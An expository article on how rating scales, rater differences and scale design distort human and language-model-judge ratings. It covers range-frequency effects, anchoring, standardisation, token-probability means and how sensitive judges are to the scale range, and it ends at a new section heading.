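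A wider range of numbers needn't make people less reliable. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the panel of twelve students was highly reliable on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. But the students could use fractions on all three scales, so the result is weak evidence about forms that offer only a few whole numbers.

Ratings on scales of different lengths must be converted before they can be compared, and the conversion can create a difference. In *The influence of user personality and rating scale features on rating behaviour* (2023), people rated images on scales of three, five or nine points. To compare three-point with five-point ratings, the researchers multiplied the three-point ratings by 1.67, which turned the lowest rating of 1 into 1.67 and the middle rating of 2 into 3.33. People who used three points then appeared slightly more generous, but the conversion alone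 could have caused this. Turning 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 3 and 5 would have matched the ends and middles of the two scales, but would still have assumed equal steps between ratings.

### How the other items change a rating

The psychologist Allen Parducci developed *range-frequency theory* in the 1960s to explain why people judge the same thing differently in different company. According to the theory, a rater compromises between two habits. One is to place an item according to how far it lies between the worst and best items in the set. The other is to use all the numbers about equally often, which places an item according to its rank. For an item of quality $s$ that ranks $r$th from the bottom among $N$ items,

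$$J=w\,\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}+(1-w)\,\frac{r-1}{N-1}$$

The judgement $J$ runs from 0 to 1, and $w$ is the weight on the range. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rating is $1+9J$. Suppose $w$ is one half and a rater sees an answer of quality 60 in one of three sets.

| Qualities in the set | Range part | Rank part | Rating of the answer with quality 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40, 60, 100 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 7.1 |
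| 0, 60, 80, 90, 100 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 4.8 |
| 50, 60, 80, 90, 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 3.0 |

The rating falls from 7.1 to 4.8 because more of the other answers are better, even though the worst and best are unchanged. It falls to 3.0 when the worst answer is also removed.

The theory also implies that the steps will be uneven within a set. In the middle row, raising quality from 80 to 90 adds 1.6 points to the rating, while raising it from 0 to 60 adds only 3.8, or about 0.6 per ten units. The same difference in quality changes the rating more where answers are crowded than where they are sparse. A rater's steps could therefore be nearly equal in one test and very unequal in the next.

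Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, studied this using speech from 187 sources, most of them computer systems. Listeners had already rated speech from all the sources together on a five-point scale. New listeners then rated smaller sets containing speech from only the top half, quarter, eighth or sixteenth of the sources.

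In the original test, no clip from the top 11 sources received a 1. When new listeners heard only those 11, many clips received a 1. The worst of the 11 lost 1.28 points compared with its original average, while no source in any of the new tests gained more than 0.15. This is roughly what range-frequency theory predicts, because removing weak items should lower the rating of the worst remaining item and leave the best item's rating unchanged. But listeners still gave high ratings more often than low ones when they had no poor speech to compare with, so they weren't judging entirely by comparison.

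The narrower test also separated good systems better. Differences were statistically significant for 25 of the 55 pairs, compared with 2 in the original test. Rankings changed only between sources that the original test had not clearly separated.

Including the same reference recordings in every test doesn't fully solve the problem. Zielinski, Hardisty and colleagues (2007) studied a type of test that includes reference recordings and found discrepancies of up to 22%, which they attributed to the range and spacing of the other recordings.

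### Anchoring and drift

Unlike range-frequency effects, which come from the other items, *anchoring* comes from a number that someone has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In the best-known experiment, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and estimated the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

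Participants in that experiment estimated a fact rather than giving a rating, but *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (2018) cites Tversky and Kahneman's article as a reason for concern about asking people to rate language on a continuous scale. The risk is most obvious when a form shows a previous rater's score or a model's suggested score, since two people who both see an 8 may agree because they saw it.

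*Drift* is a change in a rater's standards over time, which can happen even if the mix of items stays the same. *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Congdon and McQueen, 2000) followed 16 people who marked writing by more than 8,000 schoolchildren over seven days. At the end, the markers scored work from the first day again, and ten of them had become significantly harsher or more lenient. If a developer collects all of one model's ratings on Monday and all of another's on Friday, drift can look like a difference in quality. Li and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the items and varying the order in which each student used the three scales. People's standards can still change, but shuffling keeps the change from consistently favouring one model.

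### When a rater has already given a 10

A rater who gives an answer 10 and then sees a better one can only give another 10. Suppose two answers would deserve 9 and 10 if the rater could compare them. Their average is 10 if the weaker one comes first and gets a 10, but 9.5 if the stronger one comes first. The University of Surrey found this effect in listening tests, where scores for the best recordings bunched at the end of the scale.

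Some people hold back the top numbers, which leaves room for a better item but shortens the usable part of the scale. Even the word "perfect" averaged only 9.16 in YouGov's British survey. Showing raters very good and very bad examples before they start may help keep them from holding back top scores or giving them too soon, as long as the best example is about as good as anything that follows. An outdated best example would encourage raters to give 10s too soon.

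### Averages from different tests

A system's average rating can fall just because its competitors have improved. Cooper and Yamagishi give the example of Tacotron 2, a speech system whose mean opinion score was 4.53 in a 2018 paper, 4.20 in one from 2020 and 3.01 in one from 2022. These scores don't show that the system got worse, but better competitors may explain only part of the fall, because the tests also differed in their listeners, sentences and training data.

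The choice of competitors can even change which of two models has the higher average rating when the two models' own answers stay the same. Suppose model A gives two answers of quality 70, while model B gives one of 50 and one of 100. In Parducci's formula, let $w$ again be one half, and let tied answers share their average rank. If a third model adds answers of 55, 60 and 65, A's average rating is 6.2 and B's is 5.5. If the third model's answers are 80, 85 and 90 instead, A's average drops to 3.9 and B's stays at 5.5.

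A developer who wants to compare this year's model with last year's should therefore have people rate both models' answers again, in the same shuffled batch and on the same form. Including a few old answers in a new test can show that ratings have shifted, but adding a constant to every new rating may not correct the shift. In Cooper and Yamagishi's narrowest test, the worst system's ratings needed a much larger correction than the best system's.

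## Whether different raters' numbers can be pooled

Even if every rater uses equal steps, an average over several raters can go wrong. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers both have equal steps, but averaging a reading of 20 from one with a reading of 68 from the other gives 44, although both thermometers are at the same temperature. Suppose that rater $i$ gives an answer of quality $q$ the rating

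$$r_i=a_i+b_iq$$

The *stretch* $b_i$ is the number of points the rater adds for each extra unit of quality. The *shift* $a_i$ sets the rater's zero point and is lower for a more severe rater.

If every rater scores both of two models, the shifts cancel, because a rater who is two points harsher is harsher on both. The stretches don't cancel. If rater $i$ thinks model F is better than model G by $d_i$, then F's lead in the average of $n$ raters is

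$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i d_i$$

so each rater's opinion counts in proportion to that rater's stretch. If the raters score different answers, the shifts matter too.

### A wide spread and a lenient rater

Suppose two raters keep to the middle of the scale, and each gives F a 7 and G a 6. A third uses most of the scale and gives F a 3 and G a 9. G has the higher average, 7 to 5.67, although two of the three raters prefer F. If the third rater had expressed the same preference by giving F a 6 and G a 7, F would have had the higher average, 6.67 to 6.33.

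People's units do differ this much. For *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues asked 3,358 American online workers to rate the same things, including how dark a grey circle was, on a slider from 0 to 100. They estimate that 95% of people have a stretch between 0.4 and 1.6 times the average. When the average person reports a difference of 10 points, someone at the low end reports 4 and someone at the high end reports 16, so a plain mean gives the second person four times the weight of the first. These habits last, since nearly 90% of the variation in stretch remained about seven weeks later.

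A lenient rater can change which model wins if the work is divided unevenly. Suppose two raters split ten answers from each model. The strict rater gives each of F's answers a 6 and each of G's a 5, and the lenient rater gives them 8 and 7. If each rater scores half of each model's answers, F's average is 7 and G's is 6. If the lenient rater scores eight of G's answers and only two of F's, G leads by 6.6 to 6.4, even though both raters think F is a point better.

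Training doesn't remove such differences. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional raters scored similar mixes of machine translations, but their average scores varied by up to 20% either side of the mean for English to German and up to 30% for Chinese to English.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied how to assign translations to raters. Three professional translators marked the errors in every translation, and a formula turned the errors into scores. Riley and colleagues then simulated thousands of smaller studies by drawing from these scores, and checked how often repeating a study preserved the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly. For English to German, results were about twice as repeatable when one rater scored all the systems' translations of a text as when translations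 were assigned without restriction. With a fixed budget, it was also better to rate more texts once each than to rate fewer texts twice.

### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread

Researchers often try to repair the ratings afterwards by *standardising* them. They replace each rating $x$ by rater $i$ with a z-score,

$$z=\frac{x-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that rater's ratings. A z-score of 1 means one standard deviation above what the rater usually gives.

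Standardising puts F back in front in both examples. F leads by 0.8 to −0.8 when the lenient rater scores most of G's answers, and by 0.33 to −0.33 when one rater's scores are widely spread. In the second example, each rater gave only two ratings, which always become 1 and −1, so standardising amounts to taking a vote.

Standardising raters' scores can change which system ranks first. In the multimodal part of *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), the system PROMT came first by standardised scores and Lan-Bridge came first by raw scores. Riley and colleagues recommend standardising, but only weakly. They found that it helped most when the work was badly divided among raters, and that the gain was often small when one rater scored every system on the same text. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) follows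 Riley and colleagues' method.

Standardising can't straighten a curved reporting function. Suppose two raters score a weak, a middling and a strong answer, and both think the middling one is halfway between the others. The first rates them 2, 5 and 8. The second, whose function flattens near the top, rates them 2, 7 and 8. After standardising, the middling answer gets 0 from the first rater and 0.51 from the second. If everyone's function bends the same way, the raters will agree perfectly, but standardising won't remove the bend. Benjamin and colleagues found that one group's ratings were close to a straight-line function of another's, but they point out that this doesn't make anyone's ratings a straight-line function of what they feel. Shifting or stretching the ratings also can't restore the detail lost when some people round to a few favourite numbers. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that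 education predicts who does this in life-satisfaction surveys.

Standardising can also destroy information, because it treats every difference between raters' means and spreads as a difference in how they use the scale. If the lenient rater had scored only G's answers and the strict rater only F's, both models' standardised scores would average 0 however good the models were. Standardising can also hide how strongly a rater prefers one model. The rater who gave F a 3 and G a 9 may be a doctor who noticed that F recommended a dangerous dose, and standardising would give that error no more weight than another rater's mild preference for F's style.

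Standardising each rater's scores can even give weak preferences more weight than strong ones. A rater who gives nine 7s and one 8 has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the one-point difference becomes 3.3 standard deviations. A rater who gives five 3s and five 9s has a standard deviation of 3, so the six-point difference becomes only 2. Among the language-model judges that Zhu and colleagues tested, Qwen gave the five models almost the same average score, while Claude spread them widely. Standardising those averages would make the two ranges almost equal, at 2.5 and 2.6 standard deviations, although Qwen's differences were small enough to be noise.

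Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, programme chair of a machine-learning conference in 2012, as saying that adjusting reviewers' scores was generally "significantly harmful". They give this as an example of what can go wrong when each reviewer provides few scores. A reviewer with few papers may have a low average because the papers were bad.

### When a rater's scale could be anything

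Wang and Shah ask how useful ratings are if raters differ in more complicated ways than a shift and a stretch. In their model, a rater's reporting function can have any shape as long as better items get higher scores. Many researchers believe that only the order of each rater's scores is useful in that case.

In the simplest case, there are two items and two raters, and each rater is randomly assigned a different item to score. Nobody has compared the items, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess which is better and will be right half the time. Picking the item with the higher rating may do no better. Suppose the strict rater would give the better item 4 and the worse one 2, while the lenient rater would give them 9 and 7. The lenient rater's item always gets the higher rating, but it is the better item only half the time. A fixed rule that sometimes picks the lower-rated item also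 fails, because for some pairs of raters with identical scales it is wrong at least half the time. Wang and Shah therefore conclude that no fixed rule is guaranteed to beat guessing.

A randomized rule can beat it by picking the higher-rated item with a probability that starts at 50% and rises with the gap between the ratings. On a scale from 1 to 10, for example, the probability could rise by 5 percentage points for each point of difference.

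| Who scores the better item | Better item's rating | Worse item's rating | Chance of picking the better item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 4 | 7 | 35% |
| Lenient rater | 9 | 2 | 85% |

The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right 60% of the time. To see why this always works, call the raters' reporting functions $f$ and $g$, and let the better item have quality $x$ and the worse one quality $y$. The better item's lead is $f(x)-g(y)$ under one assignment and $g(x)-f(y)$ under the other. Added together, the leads are

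$$[f(x)-f(y)]+[g(x)-g(y)]$$

Both brackets are positive because each rater would score the better item higher. So if one assignment gives a gap in the wrong direction, the other gives a larger gap in the right direction. A rule that relies more on large gaps than on small ones therefore gains more from the second assignment than it loses from the first.

If the two raters do share a scale, always picking the higher rating would be right every time, but the randomised rule that provides the guarantee still sometimes picks the lower one. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, the version of the rule that coped best with a biased rater made about 9% fewer errors than guessing when one rater was biased, and only about 25% fewer when both were accurate. The result shows that the size of the gap between ratings can contain information even when nothing is known about the raters' scales, but it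 gives little reason to rely heavily on that gap.

The mean can mislead when raters use the scale differently. Suppose four raters score two answers, two raters to each. Three of them always give ratings between 5 and 6, and the fourth always gives 9 or more. Whichever answer the fourth rater scores will average at least 7, and the other at most 6, so the fourth rater's assignment alone decides which answer has the higher mean. Wang and Shah prove that neither the mean nor the median is guaranteed to beat guessing, however many raters there are.

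These are worst cases, though. If a developer keeps drawing new raters at random from the same large pool, lenient and severe raters will be spread evenly between the two answers. The better answer will end up with the higher mean, because every rater would have scored it higher. Comparing two models is harder because each gives answers of varying quality, so the shape of the reporting functions matters again.

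### Giving everyone the same thing to rate

Researchers can have everyone rate the same things to learn how each person uses the scale, rather than guessing from their ordinary ratings. Benjamin and colleagues did this with grey circles. If two people rate the same circle and one rates it 20 points darker, the difference probably comes from how they use the scale. Correcting for such differences brought people's ratings of their own height much closer to their actual height. The standardised coefficient linking the two, which would be 1 if they matched perfectly, rose from 0.49 to 0.85.

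Kaiser (2026), in slides commenting on the study, notes that the correction had only modest effects on which circumstances were associated with higher wellbeing, and asks whether this would hold outside a sample of American online workers. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that only about three fifths of the variation in how people use scales carries over from one kind of question to another, so someone who rates circles leniently may still rate lives severely.

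*Anchoring vignettes* are meant to deal with this. They are short descriptions of imaginary people, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?* (Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues, 2014) used them to compare older people in ten European countries. In the working-paper version (Angelini and colleagues, 2011), more than 90% of Danes said they were satisfied or very satisfied with their lives, compared with just over 60% of Italians. Respondents also rated two imaginary people. John was a 63-year-old widower with heart problems and little spare money, whose grandchildren visited regularly. Carry was a 72-year-old widow with arthritis, many friends and her own house. More than 20% of Danes thought John was satisfied or very satisfied, but fewer than 10% of Italians did.

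Angelini and colleagues used these ratings to estimate each person's thresholds between answers. After they adjusted for these thresholds, the difference between Danes and Italians was no longer statistically significant, and the Netherlands replaced Denmark at the top of the ranking. They calculate that about 96% of Poles would call themselves satisfied using Danish thresholds, but only 60% using Italian ones.

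The method needs two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people judge themselves and the imaginary person by the same standards. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone sees the imaginary person's life as equally good, apart from random error. Without the second assumption, a Dane and an Italian who rate John differently may simply disagree about how well John's life is going. Benjamin and colleagues also mention the economist Angus Deaton's concern that people may differ in empathy or fill in missing details from their own lives.

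To test vignette equivalence, Angelini and colleagues checked whether people in different countries ranked the two lives the same way. In every country, at least 89% gave answers consistent with Carry being more satisfied. But two people can agree that Carry is better off than John and still disagree about how well off either of them is. More encouragingly, the corrected ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.90 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, compared with 0.58 before correction, although that index measures income, education and life expectancy rather than satisfaction.

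A developer could do something similar by putting the same twenty chatbot answers in every rater's batch. If one rater scores them two points lower than another, correcting for the difference makes sense only if both raters think equally well of the answers. If one rater likes blunt advice and the other likes gentle advice, the correction would remove the disagreement that the developer might most want to know about.

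### When raters really disagree

Suppose a chatbot tells a joke about a politician, and one rater gives it a 1 and another gives it a 10. The average is 5.5, which describes neither rater's opinion. A dull joke that gets a 5 and a 6 has the same average, but both raters would probably accept it as a fair summary.

The raters' other scores can help explain the gap. If the rater who gave the 1 gives almost everything low marks, that severity may account for much of the gap. If the same rater gave 9s to several other jokes, the gap probably has more to do with this joke. Asking both raters to score the joke again a week later would show whether either number was a slip.

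Even when raters really disagree, the mean can be the right summary. If a company has to show everyone the same joke, and a point means the same amount of enjoyment for each user, the joke with the higher mean gives more enjoyment in total. A mean also makes sense when raters are estimating the same fact, such as the share of an answer's claims that are true, and their errors are independent.

The full distribution is more useful when the company can act on the disagreement. It could show the political joke only to people likely to enjoy it, but it couldn't plan that from an average of 5.5. If nine people give medical advice a 9 and one doctor gives it a 1, the company should find out why the doctor rated it so low before using the mean of 8.2.

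The median doesn't help much when raters split almost evenly into two camps, because a single rater switching camps can move it from one camp's rating to the other's. The median is more useful when most raters broadly agree and a few give extreme ratings that don't reflect their own views.

Raters have a reason to exaggerate if they know that someone will take the mean. Suppose five people think an answer deserves 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so that the mean and the median are both 6. The two who like it most can raise the mean to 7 by giving it 10s, but the median stays at 6. If all five adjust their ratings to bring the mean as close as possible to their own view, they can end up giving 1, 1, 8, 10 and 10. The mean is 6 again, but the ratings now look like a sharp split between people whose opinions differed by at most four points.

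The median removes this incentive only for raters who want the final figure for each answer to be close to their own view. A rater who wants a rival model to win can still lower the median. If the rater who thinks the answer deserves an 8 gives it a 1, the ratings become 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the median falls from 6 to 5.

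## How a language model produces a rating

A language model writes a rating the way it writes any other text, one *token* at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After a prompt for a rating from 1 to 9, nearly all the probability usually falls on those nine digits.

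### From probabilities to a number

The model first calculates a raw score $z_k$ for each token $k$, then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the *temperature*, which the developer chooses. A low temperature moves probability towards the most likely token, and a high one spreads it out. The developer can sample a token from these probabilities, take the most likely token, or calculate the probability-weighted mean, $\sum_k k\,p_k$.

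The choice can decide which of two answers gets the higher rating. Suppose a judge gives answers M and N these probabilities at a temperature of 1:

| Answer | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Likeliest rating | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 25% | 35% | 40% | 0% | 8 | 7.15 |
| N | 0% | 45% | 40% | 15% | 7 | 7.70 |

M's most likely rating is higher than N's, but N has the higher mean. If the judge draws one rating for each answer, N gets the higher rating 50% of the time, M does 18% of the time, and they tie the rest of the time. The mean is the better guide here because N's ratings stochastically dominate M's.

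Temperature changes the average rating, even over thousands of draws. At a temperature of 0.5, M's average rises to 7.28 and N's falls to 7.53, which more than halves N's lead. Near 0, the judge almost always gives the most likely rating, so M wins by 8 to 7. Two developers who use the same judge and prompt can therefore get different rankings if their temperatures differ, and few leaderboards mention the temperature they used.

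Some models write 10 as two tokens, 1 and 0, so a program that reads only the first token's probabilities will mistake a 10 for a 1. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues recorded a 1 whenever the judge produced no recognisable rating, which makes a formatting failure look like a terrible answer.

### What the mean recovers, and what it assumes

The mean beat the most likely rating in most of those experiments, largely because it produces fewer ties. Each judge rated the two answers in a pair separately, and scored one point for rating the preferred answer higher and half a point for a tie. On RewardBench, a collection of such pairs, GPT-4o scored 84.0% with the most likely rating and 88.0% with the mean. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, went from 72.2% to 79.3%.

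GPT-4o's likeliest ratings tied on 17% of the pairs, and Llama's tied on 35%. On those tied pairs, the mean rating was 72% accurate for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, so the probabilities contained a preference that the likeliest ratings didn't show. On the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate. With a 99-point scale, the likeliest ratings still tied on 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama.

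Asking the judge to explain itself before giving a number made the probabilities less informative. On RewardBench, the typical spread of GPT-4o's probabilities shrank from about 0.8 of a point to 0.3 on the nine-point scale. Once a judge has written that an answer contains a serious mistake, it is almost certain to give a low number, although on another run it might not have identified the mistake. The probabilities then reflect only the explanation it happened to write. Llama's score with the mean fell from 79.3% to 72.7%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 88.0% to 87.4%. These models date from 2024, and for a judge that reasons better, the benefit of explaining first may outweigh the loss.

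The probability-weighted mean, like any other mean, needs equal steps between ratings. Suppose a judge assigns one answer a 100% chance of a 7, and another a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 9. The second answer has the higher mean, 7.2 to 7. Under the uneven recoding that put model A ahead of model B, in which 6, 7 and 9 become 6.5, 8 and 9.5, the first answer has the higher mean, 8 to 7.7.

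Wang and colleagues also tried a method that uses only the order of the ratings. It calculates how often a rating drawn for one answer would be higher than a rating drawn for the other. On RewardBench this method scored 87.8% for GPT-4o and 78.9% for Llama, within half a percentage point of the mean's score for both models. So the mean seems to do better than the most likely rating because it uses all the probabilities, and the assumption that ratings are equally spaced seems to contribute little. But the test only measured whether the method picked the better answer, so these results don't show whether the size of a gap between two means is right.

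### Clustering, ties and repeated runs

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) studied how judges use the scale. They took 5,000 prompts, each with two answers, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. Twelve judges rated every answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their own most common rating for an answer only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

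The ratings also crowded near the top. Two of the largest judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8 out of 10. High ratings aren't wrong in themselves, since most of the answers may have been good. The damage shows in the ties. These are the results for Llama 70B, one of the better judges at separating the two answers:

| Scale | Preferred answer rated higher | Tie | Preferred answer rated lower |
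|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

Doubling the number of points on the scale removed more than a third of the ties. About 72% of the net increase in decisions favored the answer that GPT-4 had preferred, so the extra points added information but also a good deal of noise.

Averaging repeated runs can break some ties too, because ten runs split between 7 and 8 might average 7.4 for one answer and 7.6 for another. It also reduces noise. In the example above, M would have the higher average about 4% of the time with ten runs per answer, compared with 18% for a single run.

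More runs won't correct a judge that is consistently too generous, though. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten claims. The judge credited answers with 10.4% of the claims they didn't contain, but missed only 0.1% of those they did. On average, it credited each answer with 0.46 claims too many. Zhu points out that agreement between repeated runs of one prompt measures only the randomness in drawing tokens, so finding this leniency required answers whose correct scores were already known. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those five would probably help more than running the judge a hundred times.

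### When only the range changes

If a judge measured quality and then expressed it on the requested scale, changing the range would make no difference once the ratings were converted to a common scale. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-5-mini rate the same answers on thirteen ranges. Each prompt asked for a single number between a minimum and a maximum, and only those two values changed. The table gives some of the average ratings for Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

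| Range in the prompt | Average after conversion |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 |
| −5 to 5 | 97.6 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 |

A range of 0.74 to 1.48 is unrealistic for a real test, but even the ordinary change from 0–5 to 0–10 caused a drop of four points. Across six benchmarks and all the alternative ranges, 14.2% of individual ratings differed from their 0–5 value by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 5.7% by more than 20. Rounding may explain some of this, because a judge that uses only whole numbers from 0 to 5 has to rate an 88 as either 4 or 5, equivalent to 80 or 100. Ratings changed more on tasks that call for judgement, such as writing, than on tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics.

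The most extreme results came from ranges such as 6.2 to 7.2. There, 81.5% of ratings differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–100 scale. GPT-5-mini gave exactly 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, and the conversion turns that into

$$\frac{7.0-6.2}{7.2-6.2}\times 100=80$$

With a range of 6 to 7, the judge gave 7.0 even more often, but 7.0 was the maximum there, so it became 100. The instability fell to 16%. With a range of 3.7 to 4.7, the most common rating was 4.6, which became 90. But an odd maximum doesn't always cause trouble. With a range of 1.3 to 2.04, the judge mostly gave 2.04 or 2.0, and even 2.0 became about 95.

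These results suggest that the judge often chooses a familiar number near the top of the range, and that the number's exact position between the endpoints matters less. Telling the judge to give a perfect answer the maximum rating helped a great deal on a set of mathematics problems, where perfection is easy to recognise. With the 6.2 to 7.2 range, the share of ratings that differed from those on the 0–5 scale by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because few open-ended answers are obviously perfect.

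Changing the range affected comparisons between models much less than it affected their averages. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate answers from eight models on six of the ranges, and the order of the models never changed on either benchmark. The gaps between their averages were fairly stable too. On Arena-Hard, changing the range from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 lowered the best model's average from 96.4 to 89.2 and the worst model's from 42.3 to 30.0. A straight line through those two models predicts the other six models' new averages from their old ones to within 1.2 points.

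That is encouraging for anyone who averages ratings, but close agreement doesn't rule out a shared nonlinearity, as with the groups of people that Benjamin and colleagues compared. The eight models also differed widely in quality. Even the closest pair on Arena-Hard, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-12B, were 1.3 to 4.4 points apart depending on the range, so two models half a point apart could well swap ranks.

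Weak judges were far more sensitive to the rating range. Switching between 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 moved ratings by more than 10 points in 99.1% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.4.

### Whether 0 to 5 is the best scale

Two studies from 2026 seem to support opposite advice about scales. Li and colleagues had students and six language models rate the same 150 items, and they recommend a scale of 0 to 5. They measured agreement between the average student and the average model with a coefficient that reaches 1 only if the two give identical ratings. The coefficient was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that finer scales work slightly better. Ten models rated how positive or how toxic about a thousand sentences were, and people had rated the same sentences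 from 1 to 7. After conversion to the 1–7 scale, the models' typical error was 0.44 points when they used 0–1 or 0–100, and 0.55 when they used 1–7 or −3 to 3.

The results conflict less than they seem to. The first study allowed one decimal place, so even its 0–5 scale had 51 possible ratings. In the second study, the examples in the longer prompts used whole numbers on scales of 1–7 and −3 to 3, which left the judge with about seven choices. Both results are compatible with letting the judge make fine distinctions, whatever the range of the scale.

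The low agreement on 0–10 may also be due more to the students than to the models. The six models agreed with one another slightly better on that scale than on the other two, while the students agreed with one another slightly worse. The best scale also varied by task. On MT-Bench, 0–10 did best, at 0.570 compared with 0.517 for 0–5, but each benchmark contributed only 25 items, too few to be conclusive.

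*PersistBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, offers weaker support for short scales. It compared rubrics of 5 to 10 points using 30 samples and three judges, and the judges gave identical ratings most often with 5 points. Identical ratings are more likely with fewer choices, even if the judges agree no more about quality. The 5-point ratings also varied least between judges after rescaling, which is better evidence, but it comes from only 30 samples.

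Choosing between ordinary scales matters less than avoiding one that doesn't fit the question. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, changing the scale alone could move a judge's average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points out of a possible six. Most of this came from the −3 to 3 scale, which made toxicity ratings too high, probably because the judge treats 0 as "no toxicity". A harmless sentence should get −3, which converts to 1 on the 1–7 scale, but a 0 converts to 4. Without the −3 to 3 scale, changing the range moved toxicity averages by only 0.07 points on average. People also interpret negative numbers differently, so the models may have learned this from human writing.

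### Describing the criteria and describing the numbers

Whether a more detailed prompt makes a judge less sensitive to the scale depends on what the details are about. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* tested sixteen scales with five models that rated political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its length or whether it had negative numbers, moved ratings by about a tenth of the scale on average and moved about 20% of texts to a different third of the scale. Some of this movement was unavoidable because the shortest scales had only three points, and whole-number ratings can't fall between them.

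Adding a rubric that broke each quality into parts, and asking for a rating of each part before the final one, didn't reduce these shifts. They more likely come from turning an opinion into a number than from unclear criteria, which the rubric should have helped with.

The longest prompts in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study reduced the problem with the −3 to 3 scale. Unlike the rubric, they described what each number meant and gave rated examples. Kim and colleagues' instruction about perfect answers also attached a meaning to a number. These results suggest that developers should use more of the prompt to describe what kind of answer should get a 3 or a 7. That should make a judge more consistent, though it doesn't guarantee that the steps between ratings are equal.

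Wording can also change how harsh one judge is compared with another. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), language models marked school essays with a rubric and then with a paraphrase of it. The harsher judge in a pair was still the harsher one under the paraphrase in about 94% of pairs on Portuguese essays, but in only about 78% on English ones (the reported rank correlations are 0.89 and 0.56). All five changes of model version in the study also altered how harshly the judge marked, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A developer who scores this month's chatbot with an updated judge therefore can't compare the average with last month's, even if the prompt is the same.

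### Scores already in the prompt

Some systems ask a chatbot to revise an answer until a judge accepts it, and the judge's prompt may include the score from the previous round. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether that score affects the next one. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. One version of the prompt included a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a previous score. That score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

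Ratings fell for seven of the eight judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. Many texts were close to the threshold, so Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. Neither asking the judge to reason first nor warning it to ignore the note reduced the drop in ratings.

This differs from the classic rigged-wheel experiment, where a higher number led to higher estimates. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that adding the note changed the token probabilities markedly, but the size of the previous score made comparatively little difference. The judge seems to have treated the note as a sign of an earlier rejection. The note also mentioned a revision and an attempt number, so the effect can't be attributed entirely to the score.

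If every answer came with such a note, the comparison between two models might still be valid. But in a real system only the revised answers would have one, so a chatbot that improves its work could get lower ratings than one that produced the same text at the first attempt. The simplest way to prevent this is to leave earlier scores out of the prompt.

Some developers deliberately put a score in the prompt to give the judge a fixed point on the scale. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a method in which the judge first rates an answer to a different question of the same type. The prompt then includes that answer and its rating when the judge scores four candidate answers to the question of interest. The candidates share a reference point, which is fair when the aim is to pick the best of them. But the reference rating comes from a single run of the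 same judge, so if it is too high or too low, it may shift all four ratings together. Ratings for the next question, which has a different reference answer, may shift by a different amount.

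## Agreement on order and agreement on level

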